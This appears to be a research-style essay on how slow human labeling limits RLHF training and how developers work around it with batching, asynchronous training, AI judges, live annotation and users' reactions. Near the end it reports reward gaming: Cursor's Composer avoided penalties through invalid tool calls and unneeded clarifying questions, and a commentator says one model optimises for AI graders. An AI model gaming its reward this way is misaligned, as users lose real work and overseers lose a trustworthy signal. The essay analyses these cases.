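Spreading the same labels over more rounds doesn't add any reading, but every extra round adds another floor and another set of checks.

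Suppose a labeler takes about two minutes per comparison and returns 250 a day, and the floor is one day. Two minutes is close to the lower estimate for OpenAI's 2020 summarization project. A batch of 10,000 comparisons then takes:

| Labelers | Labels ÷ throughput | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 days | 1 day | 5 days |
| 40 | 1 day | 1 day | 2 days |
| 160 | 0.25 days | 1 day | 1.25 days |
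| 640 | 0.06 days | 1 day | 1.06 days |

With 64 times as many labelers, the batch finishes less than five times as fast.

Teams can partly choose how much time to spend on quality checks. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward models did better with low-confidence labels than without them, and that leaving out the workers who agreed least with others brought no improvement. Checking a batch may therefore be worth the delay mainly when the results change how people label the next one.

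### Keeping 1,000 queries open

Little's law, a basic result in queueing theory, relates the number of items in a system to how fast they pass through it. For labels it reads:

outstanding queries = throughput × turnaround time

Ziegler and colleagues wanted labelers to have 1,000 outstanding queries at any time. With that many open, collecting 60,000 labels takes 60 times as long as the turnaround for one query. The last column below assumes two minutes of reading per query and labeling around the clock.

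| Turnaround time | Labels per hour | Time for 60,000 labels | People reading at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 30,000 | 2 hours | 1,000 |
| 30 minutes | 2,000 | 30 hours | 67 |
| 4 hours | 250 | 10 days | 8 |
| 1 day | 42 | 60 days | 1 or 2 |
| 1 week | 6 | 60 weeks | fewer than 1 |

A query that takes two minutes to answer would spend 28 minutes waiting at the half-hour turnaround OpenAI reported. If 67 people were always reading, a queue of 200 would have supported the same throughput with a six-minute turnaround. A long queue is still useful when freelancers come and go, because work is available whenever they log in.

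In the bottom rows, almost nobody is reading, so hiring would not help.

### One project on three schedules

A hypothetical project needs 60,000 labels, and its 40 labelers together return 10,000 a day, seven days a week. Training a reward model takes 0.1 days, and training a policy takes three days.

- In the single-batch version, people label everything before training, with one day for the floor and one for checks.
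- In the weekly version, there are six rounds of 10,000 labels. Each has its own floor and checks, and each trains a new policy from the start.
- In the continuous version, labels come back in half an hour without further checks. One policy trains throughout, the reward model retrains 20 times, and the labels fall due at a steady rate.

| | Continuous | Weekly | Single-batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels ÷ throughput | 6 days | 6 days | 6 days |
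| Floor and checks | under an hour | 12 days | 2 days |
| Computing | 5 days, during labeling | 18.6 days | 3.1 days |
| Total | 6 days | 36.6 days | 11.1 days |

The continuous version finishes first because people and computers work at the same time. The weekly version takes more than three times as long as the single batch, although its labelers do no more work. Of the extra 25.5 days, only 10 come from people, and the other 15.5 come from training five more reward models and policies.

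A real team could shorten the weekly version by having people label the previous policy's outputs while the next policy trains, but the labels would then be somewhat out of date. The comparison also leaves out quality. The single-batch policy would probably be the worst of the three on a task like summarization, and the continuous one would learn from labels nobody had time to check.

### When computers become ten times faster

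Now suppose that all the computing in this project runs ten times faster while the labelers work as before:

| | Total before | Total after | Share spent waiting for people, before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 6 days | 6 days | 17% | 92% |
| Weekly | 36.6 days | 19.9 days | 49% | 91% |
| Single-batch | 11.1 days | 8.3 days | 72% | 96% |

For the two batched versions, this is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster:

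speedup = 1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the human share of the original time, which stays the same, and s is the factor by which the rest speeds up. For the weekly version, h is 0.49 and s is 10, so the whole project becomes 1.84 times as fast. With infinitely fast computers, it would still be only about twice as fast.

The continuous version gains nothing, because labeling already took longer than computing. But it is limited by labeling throughput, so the developer can speed it up by hiring more labelers. In the weekly version, more labelers would not shorten the minimum turnaround time or the checks, which take up 12 of the 18 human days.

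Hiring more labelers has limits in the continuous case too. If the GPT-2 summarization run took three days, 1,000 queries covered about 36 minutes of training near the start. On computers ten times faster, they would cover 3.6 minutes, barely longer than it takes to read one query. To avoid a pause at that speed, the project would have needed about 17,000 labels an hour from roughly 560 people reading at once.

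### Why people do not hold up every training step

These delays would be much longer without a reward model. The GPT-2 summarization runs used two million episodes and at most 60,000 labels, or about 33 episodes per label. If people had judged every episode, the hypothetical project's 40 labelers would have needed 200 days instead of six.

More labelers could shorten the 200 days, but the policy would still have to wait for answers before each update. The run had about 3,900 batches of episodes, and waiting half an hour for each would have taken 81 days, even with unlimited labelers. Instead, the reward model scored the batches immediately, and training depended on people only for the 20 versions of the reward model. Waiting half an hour for each version would have taken ten hours in total. Waiting for people therefore limits how often the reward model can change, but the policy can take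 many steps between those changes.

The number of training episodes per human label varied widely between projects. The GPT-2 style runs had 400. A final policy in the 2020 summarization project had about 15, although earlier policies had already used many of the same labels. InstructGPT had about eight per ranked prompt. In the two later projects, all the labels existed before the run began, so a low ratio doesn't mean that people slowed the run. A high ratio saves human time, but the policy relies longer on an uncorrected reward model.

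Theory gives some support for using few labels. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) finds that learning the reward takes only a small fraction of the samples needed to train the policy. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) reduces the number of labels further by asking for one only when the preference between two outputs is very uncertain. Labelers then have less to read, but this doesn't necessarily shorten the wait for their answers, since an algorithm may still need one answer before it can choose the next question. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a careful choice of queries with "lazy updates", which change the policy only occasionally.

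### How few rounds could be enough

The most precise results on the number of rounds come from bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options, called arms, and gets a noisy reward each time. The learner's regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best arm.

Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, studied two arms whose results arrive in batches. Their main example was clinical trials, in which doctors treat a group of patients at once and use the results to plan the next group. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the result to any number of arms. They also mention crowdsourcing, where the time people take to answer limits the number of rounds. For K arms, T choices and M batches, the best achievable regret in the worst case is roughly:

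regret = √K × T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. For 60,000 choices, the formula gives:

| Batches | Exponent of T | Regret, relative to updating after every choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 245 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 1.2 |

For T choices, about log log T batches are enough to match continuous learning, and no method can match it with substantially fewer. For 60,000 choices, log log T is 2.4 with natural logarithms and 4 with base 2. In a simulation with three arms and 50,000 choices, Gao, Han and colleagues found that an algorithm limited to four batches performed nearly as well as one with no limit on updates.

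In each batch except the last, the method tries all the remaining arms equally often, then drops those that are clearly worse. In the last batch, it uses only the arm with the best average. The early batches are small because a few trials are enough to rule out a very bad arm. With four batches and 60,000 choices, the first three batches would end after about 350, 6,600 and 29,000 choices. Fixing these points in advance works essentially as well as choosing them along the way, which would be convenient for a developer who has to book labelers early.

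The log log result is a worst-case guarantee. When one arm is clearly better, a learner that updates after every choice has much lower regret, and matching it takes more batches. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that a number of batches proportional to log T is enough to come within a constant factor of that regret. Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan's *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022) studies learners that see only which of two arms won, as in RLHF. These learners also needed a number of batches proportional to log T, as did a faster-learning method in *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022).

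The number of batches needed can be very different once prompts are taken into account. In a contextual bandit, the best option depends on a context, much as the best answer depends on the prompt. *Sequential Batch Learning in Finite-Action Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) finds that very few batches are enough if the contexts are random, but that the number grows as √(dT) if an adversary picks them, where d is the number of features that determine the reward. *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (2026) reports that newer algorithms also need only about log log T updates when contexts are drawn independently from one distribution. Developers' prompts fall between random and adversarial, since customers are not adversaries but do change what they ask for as the model improves.

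*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) considers general preferences, which need not follow a single score. Its authors treat querying people online as impossible and propose freezing the policy while they label a batch. Their guarantee holds only for batches smaller than about √T comparisons, so the number of rounds has to be at least about √T. For 60,000 labels and ten features, without the unknown constants, the results compare as follows:

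| Setting | Rounds | With 60,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed options with rewards, worst case | log log T | 2 to 4 |
| Fixed options compared in pairs | log T | 11 to 16 |
| Random contexts | log log(T/d²) | 2 or 3 |
| Adversarial contexts | √(dT) | about 775 |
| General preferences | √T | about 245 |

### What does not carry over to language models

A bandit learner can try every arm in the first batch, but a language model's starting policy rarely writes some of the answers that a later policy will favor, such as the copied summaries in the GPT-2 project. A bandit learner also estimates each arm from that arm's own results, whereas a reward model has to score answers unlike any in its training data, and the policy can exploit the resulting errors.

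The goals also differ. Regret includes every poor choice made during learning, which makes sense when each choice is a patient's treatment. A developer loses little money when a labeler reads a bad answer, and cares mostly about the final policy.

The theories closest to language models do not guarantee that log log T rounds are enough. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, the number of rounds grows with the number of features in the reward. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) has a similar result for preferences that are not based on a single score. There, the number of rounds depends on how often a model that fits the old comparisons can still predict new ones wrongly.

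Ye and colleagues used three rounds because they consider updating a language model after every comparison "not feasible". They trained a seven-billion-parameter model, with another language model as the labeler. That labeler preferred the three-round model's answers to those of a single-batch version 78 percent of the time. However, the three-round version also had the labeler pick the best of four answers to each prompt, while the single-batch version compared only two, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the rounds.

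A few large rounds of feedback may also work better than a few small ones. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested 13 personalization tasks with a fixed limit on the number of rounds. Performance improved on 4 tasks with 5 feedback examples per round and on 11 tasks with 20. Most tasks converged within five rounds. The larger rounds also provided more feedback in total, which may explain some of the gain.

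The log log result makes it plausible that a few rounds are enough, but a developer can't use it to choose the number of rounds. The evidence for using only a few therefore comes from experiments such as Wolf and colleagues' simulations, in which most of the improvement came within three rounds.

### What the language model projects reported

Published records say little about how long people took:

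| | GPT-2, 2019 | Summarization, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 | Anthropic's assistant, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | fully online | batched | batched, mostly on earlier models' answers | batched, roughly weekly at the end |
| Human labels | up to 60,000 per model | 64,832 comparisons | 33,207 ranked prompts | about 162,000 comparisons |
| Rounds | 20 reward models in one run | irregular batches, four generations of reward models | never published | about five weekly rounds after the earlier collection |
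| Turnaround time | about 30 minutes | never published | never published | never published |
| Stated reason for the schedule | keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes | improve label quality | never published | collect more comparisons of very good replies |

None of the four projects reported how long its computers waited for labels, and none cited that wait as the reason for its schedule. The claim that human response time limits training therefore rests more on calculations like those above than on measured delays.

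For developers who buy labels from a vendor, much of the delay may come before labeling starts. Lambert's *Preference Data* compares vendors' staff planning to how AI laboratories schedule large computing jobs, weeks or months ahead. A team that decides to wait and collect data from a better model often can't simply postpone its booking.

In a typical six-week contract, the first weeks go to calibration, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of later ones for poor quality. They hope to see the data improve their model by week four or five, which is eight or nine weeks after placing the order if they had to book four weeks ahead. Lambert warns that a team without a working training pipeline may have to keep collecting comparisons from models it doesn't trust, and that data it can't use promptly often goes stale.

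Booking labelers adds time once per contract, so a long contract or a permanent staff spreads that delay over more rounds. Anthropic's regular group of labelers had this advantage, though the company did not give it as a reason for keeping them.

### Researchers who work faster than people

Human response time would matter more if AI systems designed experiments and analyzed results 30 times as fast as people. While waiting one day for labels, they could do work that would take people a month. In the two minutes a person takes to read a single comparison, they could do an hour's worth. Their speed could not shorten the 18 human days in the weekly example, so it would make sense to choose each batch of queries much more carefully and run fewer rounds.

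It would not shorten the 18.6 days of computing either, unless the researchers also found more efficient ways to train. Collecting human labels would then be one of two slow steps, and might not be the slower one.

AI researchers could also run 30 projects at once and work on the others while one waits for human labels. Their total output would then depend on throughput, which a developer can buy. The delay would still limit any line of research in which each experiment depends on labels from the last one.

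Reading accounts for little of the floor. In the weekly example, floors and checks take 12 days, while reading one comparison in each of the six rounds takes 12 minutes. Labelers working in shifts, with software checking their answers, could remove much of this difference. Removing all of it would be expensive, because labeling 10,000 comparisons in two minutes takes 10,000 people ready to start at the same moment.

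The argument that labeler response time limits training is weakest when a program can check the answers or another model can judge them, because training can then run for long periods without new human labels.

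## Ways to keep training from waiting on people

A developer who can't make labelers faster can keep training while waiting for their answers, have another model do most of the judging, or train the model on people's reactions as they work with it. Each approach removes a different part of the wait, but also removes some of the checking that slower labels allow.

### Training on older answers while new ones are scored

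Reinforcement learning normally alternates between writing answers and training on them. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does both at the same time on separate processors. While the policy trains on one batch, a copy of it writes the next, so the policy always learns from answers that are one step old. If writing and scoring a batch takes time g and training on it takes time t, a step takes the longer of g and t instead of g + t, which at best halves the time.

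No person gave feedback during these runs. In the summarization and chatbot experiments, a fixed reward model, trained on comparisons from other models, scored every answer.

To measure how much stale data hurts training, the researchers had the policy write N batches of 512 summaries at once and then train on them one after another. At N = 64, the last update in each group uses summaries the policy wrote 63 updates earlier, and the whole run of 256 updates has only four rounds of writing. Results got worse as N increased, but slowly at first, with little difference between N = 1 and N = 2. PPO did best with fresh summaries and much worse with stale ones. Online DPO, with the reward model ranking pairs of new summaries, was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at N = 64. Staleness also hurt larger policies less, but using a larger reward model made no such difference.

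The timed runs used answers that were only one step old:

| Task | Time saved by overlap | Result without overlap | Result with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, 8 billion parameters | 38% | preferred to human-written answers 57.2% of the time | 57.2% |
| School mathematics, 1 billion parameters | 41% | 52.2% correct | 52.6% correct |

Noukhovitch and colleagues describe the mathematics run as 68 percent faster, which compares speeds instead of times.

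One step of overlap can only hide a wait about as long as one training step. Hiding a longer wait requires training on older answers. A three-day GPT-2 summarization run processed about 54 batches an hour, so a half-hour wait would last 27 batches and a one-day wait about 1,300, a third of the run. Counted in batches, the half-hour wait is within the range that Noukhovitch and colleagues tested, though the GPT-2 team made four updates per batch. The one-day wait is about 20 times the top of that range.

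The experiment used a fixed reward model, so it measured only the effect of training on old answers. In fully online collection, a late label from a person also delays the correction of the reward model, so the policy can exploit an error for longer.

When feedback is the slowest step, the training processors are idle some of the time. Noukhovitch and colleagues used this time for two or three updates on each batch instead of one. Their two smaller policies then achieved higher win rates from the same number of answers, but policies of all sizes moved further from the starting model to reach a given win rate. A developer waiting for human labels would have reason to be careful with extra updates, because they add to distribution shift.

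Overlap is especially useful for agents, whose tasks vary widely in length. ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 operates computers and phones by looking at the screen and clicking or typing. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), each training update begins as soon as enough attempts have finished, and unfinished attempts stay in a pool for later updates. A slow attempt doesn't delay the update, but by the time training uses it, some of its actions come from an older policy.

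### Replacing labelers with AI judges

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this method. The policy writes two answers to a prompt, a language model judge picks the better one, and the policy learns from the choice immediately. The developer can change the judge's criteria by rewriting its instructions, without retraining labelers.

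Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a chatbot on comparisons made by GPT-4o instead of people. They started with about 10,000 prompts that already had human-written answers. For each prompt, they sampled three more answers from the starting model and had GPT-4o judge all six pairs. This produced roughly 60,000 comparisons, as many as the largest GPT-2 runs used. At two minutes each, people would need about 2,000 hours to make them. After training, GPT-4o rated the chatbot's answers above the human-written ones 57.2 percent of the time, up from 31.8 percent. Some of this gain may reflect GPT-4o's biases, because it judged both the training comparisons and the final answers.

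UI-TARS-2 uses different judges for different tasks. Scripts check the score in games, and for research questions, a language model compares the agent's answers with reference answers. For open-ended tasks on websites, UI-TARS-2 itself reads the text record of an attempt and the last five screenshots, and scores whether it succeeded. It could replace human judges on these tasks only after ByteDance collected annotations from people and ran separate training to make its scores reliable.

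In 2026, Anthropic removed people from a longer loop by building agents that do alignment research. Each agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, searches the literature, proposes a way to fix one known fault in a model, trains that model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and uses safety benchmarks to decide what to try next. Anthropic considers this comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks measure whether a fix works, whereas a person might miss an agent's errors. Counting only training time, one agent could make 48 attempts in a day, which is about how long a carefully checked human label might take.

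People still have to write the criteria or build the benchmark, and then check whether the scores measure what they are meant to. This work is needed less often than labeling, but it can take longer each time, and a mistake affects every judgment made under those criteria.

### Labels that take experts an hour

AI judges would save the most time on questions that only experts can answer, but those questions are also hard for AI judges. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

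Ten researchers rated 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in response to 45 questions, with four researchers working on each question. For every five questions, each researcher spent 90 minutes rating proposals alone, then 60 minutes discussing disagreements in pairs and revising scores. This took about 90 hours of expert time in total and produced 92 comparisons after filtering, or about one per hour.

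The slow process was necessary because quick judgments were almost worthless. The table shows how often a researcher's preferences matched those of the two colleagues outside the discussion:

| Judgments counted | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those made with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Discussion helped only when the researchers ended up confident. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required a difference of at least two points on a five-point scale, which brought estimated agreement to 77 percent. A more direct check gave 83 percent, but it was possible for only 50 of the 92 pairs.

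The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, and nearly all the others scored close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Fable 5 scored only 48 percent at its lowest reasoning effort, so at least for this model, faster judging was less accurate.

Baig and colleagues found two main causes of error. Reversing the order of the proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, contrary to the rubric. On pairs of proposals written for different questions, where this matters less, Fable 5 reached 69 percent.

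Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both are among the strongest models on general benchmarks for agents.

A policy can also learn to score well with an AI judge instead of serving the user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression and doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model, but over-optimization against an AI judge would look much like this.

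Models do far better at research when experiments can settle the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems typical of AI research. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The best model, Opus 5.5, used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, but all of it is above the human level. These results don't contradict those from TASTE, because designing experiments and choosing between proposals are different skills. The important difference for training is that TasteVal's tasks return a score without asking anyone, while TASTE has only experts' opinions to compare with.

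### Correcting an agent as it acts

ByteDance also had people supervise the UI-TARS-2 agent while it worked. An annotator received a task on a virtual computer, and at each step the latest model proposed actions with written reasoning. The annotator accepted a proposal or replaced it with a better action and explanation, and the computer then ran the chosen action. In earlier projects, annotators corrected recordings of finished attempts, so they saw mistakes only after the agent had failed.

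If a person labels each action before the agent takes the next one, the delay before each label is only the time one decision takes, but the agent has to wait at every step. A task with 30 actions takes at least five minutes if the annotator needs ten seconds for each. Adding annotators lets more tasks run at once but doesn't make any single task finish sooner.

Reinforcement learning does not have to wait for these annotators, because its rewards come from the scripts and AI judges. The corrections go into supervised training. ByteDance periodically updates the model that annotators work with and the tasks they receive, so the labels are current when people make them but can become outdated before the next training cycle.

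This supervision is only partly on-policy once an annotator steps in, although the technical report describes it as strictly "on-policy". The annotator's correction leads to a screen that the model might never have reached alone, and the rest of the attempt continues from there.

Collecting annotations live can also preserve information that later labeling would lose. For another part of its training data, ByteDance first asked annotators to add their reasoning to recordings of actions they had already taken. They found it nearly impossible to reconstruct what they had been thinking, so the company had them speak their thoughts aloud as they worked. Two annotators then reviewed each recording, so live collection can still leave time for checks before training.

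Getting a second opinion on the step-by-step corrections is harder, because once an annotator has chosen an action and the screen has changed, a colleague who disagrees would have to replay the task from that point.

UI-TARS-2 did well overall, but its scores do not isolate the benefit of live correction. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on real websites, the final supervised model scored 83.7 percent, and reinforcement learning raised this to 88.2 percent. Most of the ability was therefore present before reinforcement learning, but the supervised training data also included synthetic examples and the model's own successful attempts.

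### Training on product users' reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, gets feedback from programmers without giving them a labeling task. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. In a post from September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

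0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Making a suggestion therefore increases the model's expected reward only when the suggestion has more than a 25 percent chance of being accepted. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Most of the delay comes after the user has reacted. In September 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab, its code completion model, and collect data for the next update. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, or about 25 to 33 million per update cycle, although many requests produce no suggestion. Meta's largest weekly batch for Llama 2 had about 249,000 preference comparisons.

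The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. The improvement came from the model learning when not to make a suggestion. For example, if users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

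A user's reaction is a much less careful judgment than a labeler's comparison. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. The time limit keeps the wait for a label to ten seconds at most, but records a rejection even when a programmer is reading slowly or has been interrupted. An accepted suggestion can also contain a bug that nobody notices until later.

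By March 2026, Cursor was applying the same approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company describes a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards.
2. It updates the model's weights.
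3. It runs a set of tests to look for serious declines in performance.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

Because the cycle is short, nearly all the training data comes from the current policy. Cursor considers this important because the rewards are noisy even when the data is fresh, and older data would increase the risk of over-optimization. In a test comparing versions on real users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. These improvements are small, but they were measured on people doing their own work, not a simulated task.

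Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid requests to tools, such as a file reader, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had originally discarded examples with invalid requests, so these attempts never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

Another problem was harder to recognize because clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of attempting a risky edit. The reward did not limit this behavior, and without a fix Composer would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the change in its monitoring and adjusted the reward.

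Cursor argues that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with when real users are involved, because they want the work done. But the clarifying questions show that users' reactions alone don't fix a badly designed reward. Someone at the company still had to notice the pattern, find the cause and change the reward, which takes human time however quickly new versions come out.

Users may also take longer to react. Composer now receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects future agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with users returning only every few hours or less often. Each judgment would then be more informative because it would cover a complete result, but there would be fewer judgments and training would wait longer for each one.

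### The delays and checks that remain

| Method | Delay that remains | Quality control that is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | the full turnaround time before a label can correct the reward model | none on the labels, but the policy changes more before a correction arrives |
| AI judges | seconds or minutes per judgment, plus the time people need to write criteria and audit results | a human view of each output |
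| Live annotation | one human decision per action, then the wait for the next training cycle | an easy second opinion before the agent moves on |
| Product users | seconds to an hour for a reaction, then hours for a new version | instructions, selection of labelers and agreement checks |

Overlapping labeling with training is the only one of these methods that can keep carefully checked human labels, but it works poorly when the checks take days. AI judges remove much more of the delay, but their mistakes are more dangerous than a labeler's occasional mistake because one judge can repeat the same error across the whole dataset. Product users give feedback quickly and in large numbers, but only after a developer has released a model that people want to use. By the time users react to a bad version, they have already had to work with it.

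Even a modest human audit can become the main delay once everything else is fast. In the hypothetical weekly project, six rounds took 36.6 days. With instant AI judges and one day of human auditing per round, they would take 24.6 days, most of it spent on computing. If computing then became ten times faster, the total would fall to about 7.9 days, six of them spent on auditing.
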